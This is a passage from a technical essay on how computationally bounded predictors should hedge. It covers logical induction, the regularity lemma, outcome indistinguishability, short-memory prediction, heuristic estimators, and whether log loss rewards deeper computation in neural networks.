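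This condition is weaker than a ban on Dutch books because it rules out only unlimited winnings by fast strategies, so it allows hedged probabilities. Someone who has computed the digit of pi at place 10²⁰ can still buy a $1 bet on that digit from a logical inductor for 10 cents and gain 90 cents, perhaps on many days.

Ordinary bets on proofs measure the chance that someone will have a proof by a deadline, which differs slightly from the chance that the statement is true. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) gives an example in which Alice stakes 50 units that Bob will have no proof by the deadline and Bob stakes 10 that he will, which implies a 1 in 6 chance that he will. A false statement and a true one with a very long proof would both get low prices in such a market. Logical induction avoids a deadline by valuing unsettled shares under every truth assignment that remains possible.

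### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. Each day it takes four steps.

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. A program that doesn't produce a valid strategy in time makes no trade. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list, and on day n only the first n take part.
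2. **Give them budgets.** For each whole number b, the algorithm makes a version of each trader that can lose at most b dollars. If the trader's past trades could already have lost that much, this version stops trading. Otherwise the algorithm shrinks the day's trade just enough to keep it within budget.
3. **Combine them.** The algorithm adds up all these trades, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The losses of all the budgeted traders then come to at most $2 in total, so if any one of them could make unlimited profits, the combined trader could too.
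4. **Find the prices.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, under which every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point. Consider the map that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the combined trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm approximates a fixed point by trying lists of rational prices one after another. The combined trader's total gain over all days is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so neither it nor any trader inside it exploits the market.

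In a small invented example, two traders with competing strategies determine the price of a sentence. At price p, one buys 3(0.1 − p) shares and the other buys 0.6 − p, where negative numbers are sales. Together they buy 0.9 − 4p shares, so the price is set at 0.225, where this total is zero. If the second trader keeps losing its bets, its budget increasingly limits its trades, and the price moves towards 0.1.

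The strategies have to be continuous because a sentence can refer to its own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. A continuous strategy that goes from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

### The price of an unknown digit

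The main example in *Logical Induction* is the sequence of sentences "the digit of pi in place Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In the usual definition, the first three places are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number far too long to write out. The sentences are short, so a program can easily produce the nth one by day n, long before anything could compute the digit.

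Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n were below 9 cents infinitely often. In outline, a trader could buy a share on such days, waiting each time until a proof settles the previous share. If about one share in ten pays $1, the trader gains more than a cent per share on average, and the total profit grows without limit. The same argument applies to selling above 11 cents, and to any other margin around 10. The price must therefore tend to 10 cents, provided the digits are as unpredictable as they look.

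The exact condition uses weightings. A weighting is a sequence of numbers w₁, w₂, … between 0 and 1, with an infinite sum, that a polynomial-time program can specify as a continuous function of the prices so far. Write tᵢ for 1 if sentence φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is disprovable. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

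If every weight is 0 or 1, a weighting selects a subsequence, and the condition means that no fast rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, selects a subsequence with a different share of true sentences. Suppose a polynomial-time program can write down the sentences, each sentence is provable or disprovable, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p. The theorem is that Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

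This determines which frequency to use. The probability must already reflect any frequency that a fast betting strategy could keep profiting from, and where no such strategy does better than the base rate, the base rate is the right probability. For pi, the result depends on the unproved assumption that the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function are pseudorandom.

If arithmetic proves that exactly one of k sentences is true for each n, and a polynomial-time program can write the sentences down, then the sum of their prices on day n tends to 1 as n grows. The market's prices for the ten possible values of a digit can therefore approach a proper probability distribution before the market can determine which value is correct.

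### Timely learning and calibration

When sentences follow a pattern, a logical inductor can assign them accurate probabilities before they are proved or disproved. If a polynomial-time program writes down a sequence of theorems φₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 1, however long the proofs are. If the sentences are disprovable instead, the probabilities tend to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. They imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input, running the program proves that the output is one of the three. A logical inductor eventually gives these sentences probabilities near 1 on the day it first has to assess them, perhaps long before the program could finish. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

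"Logical Induction" calls such learning "timely", but this refers only to pairing the nth sentence with the nth day. For any margin ε, there is a day after which the price stays within ε of the right value, but the theorem puts no limit on how late that day comes.

The calibration theorem concerns the sentences whose prices fall in some range. It again applies to any sequence of provable or disprovable sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down, and the range can run between any rational numbers a < b. Sentence i counts fully if its price on day i is inside the range by at least a small margin δᵢ, partly if it is inside by less than that, and not at all if it is outside. A polynomial-time program must also compute the margins. If the total count is infinite, the share of truths among the counted sentences either converges to a value between a and b or comes arbitrarily close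 to some such value infinitely often.

Calibration can look very bad in that second case. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence in which the first sentence stands alone, the next 10 are all equivalent to one another, then the next 100, and so on. In each cluster, the sentences are all true if a certain Ackermann digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give every sentence about 50 per cent. But each new cluster makes up about 90 per cent of all the sentences so far, so when a cluster ends, the share of true sentences is always either about 90 per cent or more, or about 10 per cent or less. The best available probabilities can therefore have a poor calibration record over any finite period.

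Feedback, meaning that each answer is available before the next prediction, allows a stronger guarantee. Suppose a weighting counts only the days f(1) < f(2) < …, where f(n) > n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). If a program can also work out whether the sentence for day f(n) is true in time proportional to f(n + 1), the weighted average of price minus truth tends to 0. The theorem on pseudorandom sequences has a more general version that tests only weightings with long enough gaps between sentences. Under this version, the prices in the cluster example do tend to 50 cents.

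### What the guarantees leave out

These results all concern behavior in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, even if every price is set to zero for the first trillion days. No finite record of a system's probabilities can therefore show whether it is a logical inductor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no usable estimate of the computation it needs for a task. Guarantees for a fixed amount of time have to come from elsewhere, mainly complexity theory.

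The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say that its convergence bounds are poor. The algorithm searches for prices by checking possible lists of them. If the combined trader deals in 50 sentences, checking one list can mean going through 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, assignments of true and false. With prices in whole cents, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ lists to try. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a tighter limit on the traders' running time would give a faster but weaker inductor.

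Even in the long run, hedging doesn't replace the missing computation. On the Ackermann sentences, a probability of 0.1 has an expected log loss of 0.47 bits per sentence at the time of the prediction. The loss stays at that level as n grows, because each new digit is still infeasible to compute in time. The probabilities go to 0 or 1 as the deductive process catches up, but that still requires computing the digits. Provability induction saves computation only where a quickly computable pattern makes the proofs unnecessary. In another of the paper's examples, exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, and it is hard to tell which. The probabilities in each group soon add up to about 3, but this doesn't identify the true sentences. The algorithm also has no way to decide which sentences should get more computation.

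A simple hedged probability can come from a complicated computation. To price a distant digit at 10 cents on day n, the logical-induction algorithm runs up to n trading programs, tracks what each could have won or lost, and tries lists of prices until one passes. This is an internal search, and some of the trading programs run searches of their own. The Benford algorithm tests every short program as a possible reference class. Someone who saw only the answer of 10 per cent could not distinguish either algorithm from a program that prints 0.1.

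Good hedges do not always require search. A predictor that is only asked about distant digits of pi can store the number 0.1, just as a stored 0.301 passes the original Benford test. The two algorithms are complicated because they must find the right hedge for any sequence, which means ruling out every pattern that a fast program could use. A trained network might not have to do this when it runs. Training could rule out these patterns in advance, for the kinds of question in the training data, and leave only the resulting rates in the network.

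### From probabilities to decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, ask how an agent should act on questions whose answers it can't compute. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the binary digit of pi at place 10¹⁰⁰. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and then choose. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6.

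Their agent faces a sequence of such choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rivals are hypotheses, fast programs that also recommend an option and promise a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" has to meet two conditions:

- In the limit, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

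Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known sum x or the binary digit of pi at place 2^t. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly x. Its recommendation always earns what it promises, so the agent's estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, this earns 0.5 on average, which exceeds the promise, so the estimate must also reach 0.49 and, by the same reasoning, every other number below 0.5. The agent must then earn what it estimates, which it can do only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known sum when x is above 0.5. It therefore learns to value an unknown digit at 0.5 without being given a rule to do so.

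The construction resembles logical induction. The hypotheses bid for control of each decision, each bidding no more than its wealth. The winner pays what it promised and collects the actual reward, and a small allowance lets every hypothesis keep bidding. But the resulting agent need not have coherent beliefs, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could add coherence. They also explain that one can't simply maximise expected reward using a logical inductor's prices, because that would require probabilities for what would happen if the agent took an option it doesn't take.

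They hold that no theory of hedging can give practical odds for a single statement such as Goldbach's conjecture, so an agent has to learn good odds from long sequences of similar problems. They also prove that if the hypotheses include everything computable within a given time bound, the agent itself can't run within that bound, as long as it infinitely often has a real choice and an estimate below 1. Multiplying the bound by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes gives it enough time. A bounded predictor therefore can't meet this standard against every rival that uses as much computation as it does.

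Programs that have to predict one another could also use logical induction. FairBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove within its time budget that the opponent will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) proposes that such a program use logical induction to assign a probability to its opponent's cooperation while it is still looking for a proof.

### Testing real models with small traders

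The criterion requires an infinite sequence of days, so nobody can check a language model against it directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, keeps the traders but limits each to a bet on at most k logically related claims, with a total stake of 1. It scores a model by the largest profit that such a bet guarantees, whichever claims are true. If a model gives 60 per cent to a claim and 50 per cent to its negation, a trader can sell half a share of each, collect 55 cents and pay out exactly 50. Finding the best bet takes polynomial time for a fixed k, but checking that no bet of any size guarantees a profit is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method.

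Training with log loss doesn't protect a model from such traders. Dragonevskiy considers a body of text by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Their writing style correctly identifies the author 60 per cent of the time. The predictor with the lowest possible log loss gives the claim 60 per cent when the question is in the first author's style and 40 per cent when it is in the second's. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 gains 20 cents for certain. A larger model or more text doesn't change this. As Dragonevskiy acknowledges, both figures are correct predictions of the text. They conflict only when someone reads them as the probability that the claim is true.

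Dragonevskiy reports that models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters gave nearly consistent probabilities within one question format, but bets that combined formats, or a claim with its negation, guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training against a trader that places such bets cut the profit from negation bets about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative probabilities until Dragonevskiy added a term for calibration. In the 7-billion-parameter model, almost perfect consistency came with almost maximal confidence on most questions.

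Probabilities can be coherent and still be unjustifiably confident. A model that gives 7 a probability of 99.1 per cent for every distant digit of pi, and 0.1 per cent to each of the other nine values, is coherent, and no trader has a guaranteed profit against it. If the digits are pseudorandom, a logical inductor could not do this for ever, because its traders also profit from frequencies over many digits. However, the theorems set no limit on how long it could continue.

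## How good can a cheap hedge be?

Unlike logical induction, complexity theory offers guarantees for a predictor that must answer within one minute or 80 layers. It has the narrower aim of finding how large a program must be for its hedge to pass every test in a collection fixed in advance.

### Passing a fixed collection of tests

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved the central result, which complexity theorists call the regularity lemma. Let g(x) be the true answer to question x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let F be a collection of tests, where a test is a function f that gives each question a number between 0 and 1. For any g, any F and any tolerance ε, there is a predictor h, built from about 1/ε² of the tests, such that every f in F satisfies

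|E[f(x)g(x)] − E[f(x)h(x)]| ≤ ε.

The simplest tests give 1 to the questions in some group and 0 to all others. For these, the condition means that h's probabilities for the group add up to nearly the true number of yeses, with the error measured as a share of all questions. The lemma holds even if g, the true answers, is far too hard for any computer to work out, and h still needs only about 1/ε² tests, or 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01.

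One proof builds h step by step. Start with the same middling prediction for every question. Look for a test whose average product with the error, E[f(g − h)], is larger than ε in either direction. If there is one, add ε times that test to h (or subtract it, if the error runs the other way), cut off anything below 0 or above 1, and look again. If there is none, h already passes. The process has to stop because every correction lowers the mean squared error. Leaving out the cut-off, the drop for an added test is

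E[(g − h)²] − E[(g − h − εf)²] = 2εE[(g − h)f] − ε²E[f²] ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε².

The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² corrections. The cut-off makes the calculation longer but doesn't change the bound. This is a form of boosting, a standard machine learning technique that combines many weak rules into one better predictor.

In the earlier chess example, White is ahead on pieces in half the positions and can win 70 per cent of those. If the test is "White is ahead on pieces" and the tolerance is 0.01, a prediction of 50 per cent gives an average product of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is too large. The prediction for those positions then rises in steps of one percentage point until it reaches 68 per cent, where the product is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The lemma's hedge can therefore stop slightly below the actual win rate.

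Trevisan and colleagues also show that h's average distance from the truth is at most about twice that of any single test. Much of that factor of two comes from the choice of measure, which penalises hedging. Committing to the piece-counting rule gives an average distance of 0.30, while the calibrated 70 per cent gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. As before, the hedge scores better under log loss.

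The lemma also helps locate the hard questions. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that if every small program gets at least some fixed share of the answers wrong, there is a "hard core" of questions on which small programs barely beat a coin toss. Trevisan and colleagues rederive this by giving each question a weight equal to the distance between h and the truth. In the chess example, the 70 per cent of positions where the rule is right each get a weight of 0.3, and the 30 per cent where it is wrong each get 0.7. Both groups then have a total weight of 0.21, so the rule is right half the time in the reweighted collection.

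The search for useful tests happens when h is built. The finished predictor only evaluates the chosen tests and adds up the results, so it needs no search unless a test itself includes one.

### What a user can detect

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, apply the same idea to predictions about people. They imagine that every outcome is already fixed, yes for half the population and no for the rest, and that no efficient observer can guess a person's outcome noticeably better than chance. The best computationally feasible prediction is then 50 per cent for everyone. No efficient observer could distinguish these fixed outcomes from fair coin tosses.

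Outcome indistinguishability compares two sets of records. The first pairs each person with their real outcome, and the second pairs each person with an outcome drawn at random using the predictor's probability for that person. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a given class, the rates at which the test accepts records from the two sets differ by at most ε.

How hard this is depends on what the tests can see. Dwork and colleagues illustrate it with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival:

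- With no access, the board sees only the patients' files and the outcomes.
- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients.
- With oracle access, it can ask for predictions about any patient it likes, including invented ones.
- With code access, it can read the program.

Giving the tests no access corresponds to multi-accuracy, where the average prediction is about right within every group the tests can identify. Sample access corresponds to multicalibration, which is stricter. Within each such group, about 70 per cent of the people who receive a prediction of 70 per cent must have a positive outcome, and likewise for every other value. Ordinary calibration allows the case that Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe, in which a single predicted cancer risk of 60 per cent covers two very different subgroups. Multicalibration rules this out if some test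 in the class can identify the subgroups.

For both of these levels, if the tests are circuits with s logic gates, a predictor with on the order of s/ε² gates is enough, however complex nature is. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) makes the link to the regularity lemma explicit and strengthens the lemma so that the tests also receive as input a summary of the question on which the prediction depends. Replacing each prediction with the real frequency for that summary then gives multicalibration.

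A user who can run only the tests in the class can therefore tell the hedge from the truth with an advantage of at most ε on each record. A user with more computing power may do better, and Trevisan and colleagues prove that this gap between users is unavoidable in general. For any size s, they choose a target function from a family of hash functions, which scramble their inputs so thoroughly that every predictor of size s is almost uncorrelated with the result. But a circuit only moderately larger than s can compute the target, so a user with that circuit can expose the predictions by comparing them with its output.

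*Supersimulators* (2025) partly gets around this by changing the order of the choices. In the counterexample, the predictor's size is fixed first, and a target is then chosen to make it fail. If the size may instead depend on the target, then for any constant ε, some polynomial-size predictor passes even tests that are polynomially larger than itself. In outline, the construction repeatedly finds a larger test that the current predictor fails and builds that test into the predictor. Each round lowers the squared error, which limits the number of rounds. The resulting sizes are only of theoretical interest. With a tolerance of 0.1 there could be 100 rounds, and if each round squared the size, the final exponent would be 2¹⁰⁰.

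Dwork and colleagues point out two readings of their positive results. A bounded learner can produce a model that survives very thorough inspection, but that model may still be wrong, and no efficient inspection of the outcomes will reveal the error.

### Predicting from a short window

The regularity lemma concerns separate questions. A predictor that reads a sequence, such as text, can also save effort by discarding most of what came before. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) compares such a predictor with an ideal one that uses the whole past and the sequence's true distribution. If the past and the future share I bits of mutual information, the best predictor that uses only the last L symbols has an average excess loss of at most I/L bits per symbol. With I = 20 and L = 200, that is 0.1 bits.

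The reason is simplest for a stationary sequence, one whose statistics don't change over time. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) gives the exact cost of a window of L symbols, which is the information that the older past still holds about the next symbol once the window is known:

e(L) = I(next symbol; older past | last L symbols).

Suppose a predictor starts with an empty memory and observes L symbols, with excess losses e(0), e(1), …, e(L − 1). By the chain rule for mutual information, these losses add up to the information that the earlier past provides about the L new symbols, which is at most I. A longer window never increases the excess loss, so e(L) is no larger than the average of these losses, which is at most I/L. Sharan and colleagues' intuition is that whenever the predictor predicts a symbol badly, that symbol must contain information about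 the past, and there are only I bits of such information to learn.

It doesn't matter how far back the dependencies reach. Sharan and colleagues apply the theorem to hidden Markov models, in which a system moves at random among n hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Here I is at most log₂ n, or about 20 bits for a million states, even if the starting state affects the output for ever. In one of their examples, the system repeats a binary string of length n for ever, and a predictor can recognise its place in the string from a number of recent symbols proportional to log n.

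Window predictors save memory but need much more data. The obvious way to learn the best one is to keep a table of what followed each possible window, which takes on the order of d^(L+1) sequences for windows of length L over an alphabet of d symbols. For a binary alphabet and a window of 200, that is about 3 × 10⁶⁰. A learner with unlimited computation would need far less data, because a hidden Markov model with n states has only on the order of n² + nd parameters, and a comparable number of observations is enough for any fixed accuracy.

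But Sharan and colleagues show that a fast learner can't make use of this in general. They assume it is hard to certify that certain random systems of constraints are far from satisfiable. Under that assumption, for some hidden Markov models, every algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d needs d^(Ω(log n/ε)) observations to bring the average excess loss down to ε. The Ω means the exponent is at least some constant times log n/ε, so the table is close to the best a fast learner can do. This result applies to large alphabets. For small ones, they prove a similar result by assuming that parities are hard to learn from noisy examples. The window can't be much shorter either, because for some models even a predictor with unlimited computation needs one proportional to log n/ε.

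The theorem is consistent with the earlier one on pseudorandom generators because a short window limits what a predictor remembers, but using that window can still take an enormous amount of computation. A generator with a 256-bit seed produces output whose past and future share at most 256 bits of information, so a window of 2,560 bits should bring the excess loss down to 0.1 bits per output bit. The best window predictor in this case is either a table with up to 2²⁵⁶⁰ rows or a program that works out the seed. No fast predictor can save more than about two bits over the entire output.

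### Estimating what nobody has computed

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) judges the hedge against all fast methods instead of a fixed list of tests. To a reasoner with limited computation, the answer to a problem it can't solve is a random variable whose expected value it should estimate. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably lower mean squared error on a given distribution of questions.

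The boosting argument shows that an optimal estimator passes every fast test. If some fast test were noticeably correlated with an estimator's errors, adding a small multiple of the test would lower the squared error, so the estimator would not be optimal. The regularity lemma doesn't guarantee that an optimal estimator exists, because h grows with the tests and there are polynomial-time tests of every polynomial size. Kosoy proves that one exists in some settings and finds many parallels with ordinary probability theory.

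All of these guarantees are averages over many questions. For a single mathematical statement, people often rely on a rough argument. For example, they can estimate how many ways there are to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes. About 7.85 per cent of the numbers up to a million are prime, and 500,000 pairs of positive whole numbers add up to a million. If the two members of a pair were prime independently of each other, about 3,080 pairs would consist of two primes. But the members of a pair are both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to about 6,160. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on in the same way brings it to about 5,400, compared with a true count of 5,402.

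In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm. Their "heuristic estimator" takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It treats two quantities as independent until an argument shows a connection between them. Unlike a proof, such an argument can be overturned by a later one, as parity overturned the first estimate above. They list coherence conditions that the estimator should satisfy, and suggest Boolean circuits as a simple place to try it. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept all the intuitively sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

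*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates of some kind of quantity are too low, it should already have raised them. The regularity lemma places a similar requirement on h, but here the estimator itself serves as the test.

The programme has produced an estimator for one narrow problem, supported by both a proof and measurements. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, with known weights. Its average output over random inputs is a fixed number, but computing it exactly is usually infeasible. The standard way to estimate it is to run many random inputs through the network and average the results.

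Their method estimates the distribution of activations in each layer without running the network on any inputs. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and updates the cumulants layer by layer. The basic version keeps terms up to some order K and largely ignores the rest, so a larger K gives better estimates but takes longer.

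For a target mean squared error of order ε², sampling takes time of order n²/ε² in a network with n units per layer. The best version of the new method takes time of order n/ε² if the target is strict enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, as expected, since sampling takes about a billion draws to produce a single one-in-a-billion event.

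These results are for untrained networks with random weights. A trained network has structure that random weights lack, and a method that ignores higher-order terms could easily miss it. The proofs also require a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used the more common ReLU. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with depth, roughly as (layers/width)^K.

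### Rare questions

A predictor can have a small average loss even if it does no better than chance on the questions that matter. An excess loss of 0.1 bits per symbol over 200 symbols comes to 20 bits, the same as assigning 50% to each answer on 20 yes-or-no questions. Sharan and colleagues consider this a reason to distrust average error. They argue that it gives too much credit for guessing words like "a" and "the", so a predictor can score well while failing to follow the story. They suggest scoring a predictor only at selected points, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to uncommon symbols.

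The regularity lemma has the same weakness. The tolerance ε limits a group's error averaged over all questions, so the average error within the group can be as large as ε divided by the group's share of the questions. With a tolerance of 0.01, the predictor could give a probability of 0 to every question in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the total, when the right answer is always yes, and still pass. Limiting the error to 10 percentage points in a group that makes up one question in a thousand requires a tolerance of 0.0001, which raises the bound on the number of tests from 10,000 to 100 million.

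Under log loss, a single confident mistake of this kind makes the total loss infinite. Keeping every prediction between ε and 1 − ε takes little computation and caps the loss on one question at log₂(1/ε), or 6.64 bits for ε = 0.01. This changes the result of any test by at most ε, but it does not improve the answers.

### When the hedge is as hard as the answer

So far, the size of the hedging program has depended on the tests, not on how hard the truth is to compute. Dwork and colleagues found that this changes once a test can make its own queries to the predictor. Their general construction for this oracle access needs about s·q^(O(1/ε²)) gates, where q is the number of queries a test may make. They also give evidence that no construction can use far fewer gates.

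The evidence comes from a sequence of functions, each harder than the last, with the questions divided into one group for each function. Anyone who has the answers for one group can quickly work out any answer in the next. The first test computes the easiest function itself and checks the outcomes in the first group. The second test can't compute the second function unaided, but it can ask the predictor for answers in the first group and work upwards from those. Each later test uses the group below in the same way. A hedge of 50 per cent fails, because outcomes drawn at 50 per cent are wrong half the time and the test can tell. To pass them all, the predictor has to compute even the hardest function correctly on nearly all inputs. (The full proof also has to repair the predictor's occasional mistakes, since each test relies on many of its answers.)

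Dwork and colleagues do this with the problem of counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to one another. In a network of n points, known methods for counting cliques of size k take time that grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. If no method can do substantially better, passing the tests is about as hard as computing the true answers, even though each test takes time that grows roughly as n³.

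They conclude that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should at least be able to query the program. The same result limits the use of hedging in any predictor whose users choose the questions. When users can check the answer to a hard question by combining the answers to many easy ones, they will notice a hedge that a passive observer would miss.

### Hedges that break Bayes' rule

Even a predictor that hedges as well as its computation allows may have to contradict itself. The clearest case involves a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function f (easy to compute but infeasible to invert) that rearranges the strings of n bits. Choose x uniformly at random and let y = f(x). By the ordinary rules of probability, there are two equivalent ways to find the probability of the pair:

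P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

On the left-hand side, a fast predictor loses n bits on x, which is random, and almost nothing on y, which it can compute from x. On the right-hand side, it loses n bits on y, which is also uniformly random, and then has to predict x without being able to recover it from y.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the extra loss eventually exceeds c log₂ n bits for every constant c. If it didn't, one could guess x by sampling from the predictor's distribution. The predictor's average loss on x would be at most c log₂ n bits, so the guess would be right with probability at least 1/n^c. This would be a fast way to invert f with more than a negligible chance of success, which is impossible because f is a one-way function.

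Any polynomial-time model that fits the easy direction must therefore violate Bayes' rule. If its forward predictions are within ε bits of perfect, then for large enough n, the left-hand product exceeds the right-hand one by a factor of more than n^c · 2^(−2ε) for at least one x. The true gap may be far bigger. For 100-bit strings, a predictor that hedges uniformly over x gives the pair a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in one direction and 2⁻²⁰⁰ in the other. Such a contradiction is easy to find, because one can pick x first and then compute y.

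The predictor could restore consistency by hedging uniformly in both directions, as if it could not compute f. Its probabilities would then obey Bayes' rule, but it would incur a log loss of n bits on forward questions that it could have answered exactly. The incoherent predictor therefore has a lower log loss on those questions. Logical inductors avoid this conflict only because they have unlimited time to become coherent.

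Finzi and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in a transformer trained on eight steps of rule 30. This cellular automaton updates each cell in a row based on its own state and those of its two neighbours, and researchers believe it is hard to run backwards. The transformer reached the lowest possible loss when it predicted the final row from the initial one, but in the reverse direction its loss stayed above the minimum as the rows grew longer.

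People often want a predictor to infer causes from effects, such as rain from wet grass, which is harder than predicting effects from causes. Where the harder inference is computationally infeasible, a bounded version of the Predictor in the Scientist AI design can match the Bayesian posterior in the easier direction and hedge in the harder one, but the two sets of answers will be inconsistent with each other.

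## Does log loss still pay for deeper computation?

A chess predictor that can only count pieces does best by assigning a probability of 70 per cent, which gives an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that can follow the lines of play has an average loss of 0.08 bits. Log loss has no term for computation, so the deeper predictor scores better however much computation it uses. The hedge is the best answer for a given amount of computation, but deeper computation can still reduce the loss by 0.80 bits.

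Hedging does reduce the benefit of deeper computation. A predictor that overconfidently assigns 99 per cent probability to its guesses loses 2.00 bits per position, and switching to deep computation would cut that loss by 1.92 bits. Once the predictor has learned to hedge, the same switch cuts the loss by only 0.80 bits. Better quick rules reduce the benefit further. If a rule were right 95 per cent of the time, a calibrated hedge would lose 0.29 bits, and deep computation would cut that by 0.21. The benefit reaches zero only when deeper computation doesn't improve the predictions.

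### A choice made in training

In a network of fixed depth, a circuit (a group of weights that together carry out some computation) runs whether or not the question needs it. Whether the network hedges therefore depends on which circuits training has built, rather than on a decision made for each question. A search circuit takes up parameters and layers that could have done something else.

Suppose that a search circuit would help on a fraction f of all predictions and save s bits on each of those. Let g be the average number of bits per prediction that the same capacity would save in its best other use. The lowest loss then goes to the network with the search circuit if

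f × s > g.

If deep computation saves 0.8 bits on one prediction in 100,000, it lowers the average log loss by 0.000008 bits per prediction. A rule for completing a common phrase might save only 0.1 bits each time, but if the phrase comes up once in 10,000 predictions, the rule lowers the average by 0.00001 bits. A network with room for only one of them would therefore get a lower loss by learning the phrase rule.

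Over a training set of 10 trillion predictions, the search circuit would still save 80 million bits. Under a measure that penalizes only program length, such as time-bounded entropy, that saving would easily justify a search program of a few thousand bits. The network leaves out the search circuit only because using the same space for something else reduces log loss more.

Larger networks have more space. Suppose that the part of the loss above its floor is 1 bit per prediction at a billion parameters, and that it falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.07, the exponent that Finzi and colleagues calculated for compute. One extra parameter then saves 0.07 times the remaining loss, divided by the number of parameters. Dividing 0.000008 by this saving gives the size of the largest search circuit that is worth having:

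| Parameters in the network | Saving from one extra parameter (bits per prediction) | Largest search circuit worth having (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 114,000 |
| 100 billion | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 16 million |
| 1 trillion | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 185 million |

The figures are illustrative, but the direction of the effect should hold wherever returns to size diminish. As a network grows, it runs out of ordinary uses for its capacity, so larger circuits for rare questions can become worthwhile. A small network may therefore hedge on a question whose answer a larger one computes, even with the same data and the same loss function.

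If one look-ahead circuit served chess, Go, logic puzzles and stories about people making plans, its value would be the sum of f × s over all of them. Similarly, in the toy model in Hubinger and colleagues' paper, search becomes worthwhile when a network faces many kinds of situation. However, a shared circuit needs extra weights to translate each kind of question into a common form, and these also take up capacity.

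Depth is a separate limit. If a computation needs 100 steps, each using the result of the one before, it doesn't fit into 80 layers without a shortcut, no matter how often the computation comes up.

### The value of a computation

Researchers in metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, have studied a similar trade-off. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the decision that follows, minus a penalty for the time it takes. A chess program that follows this approach stops searching when more search is unlikely to improve its move by enough to justify the delay. Eric Horvitz had developed related ideas in the late 1980s, with medical decisions under time pressure as one application.

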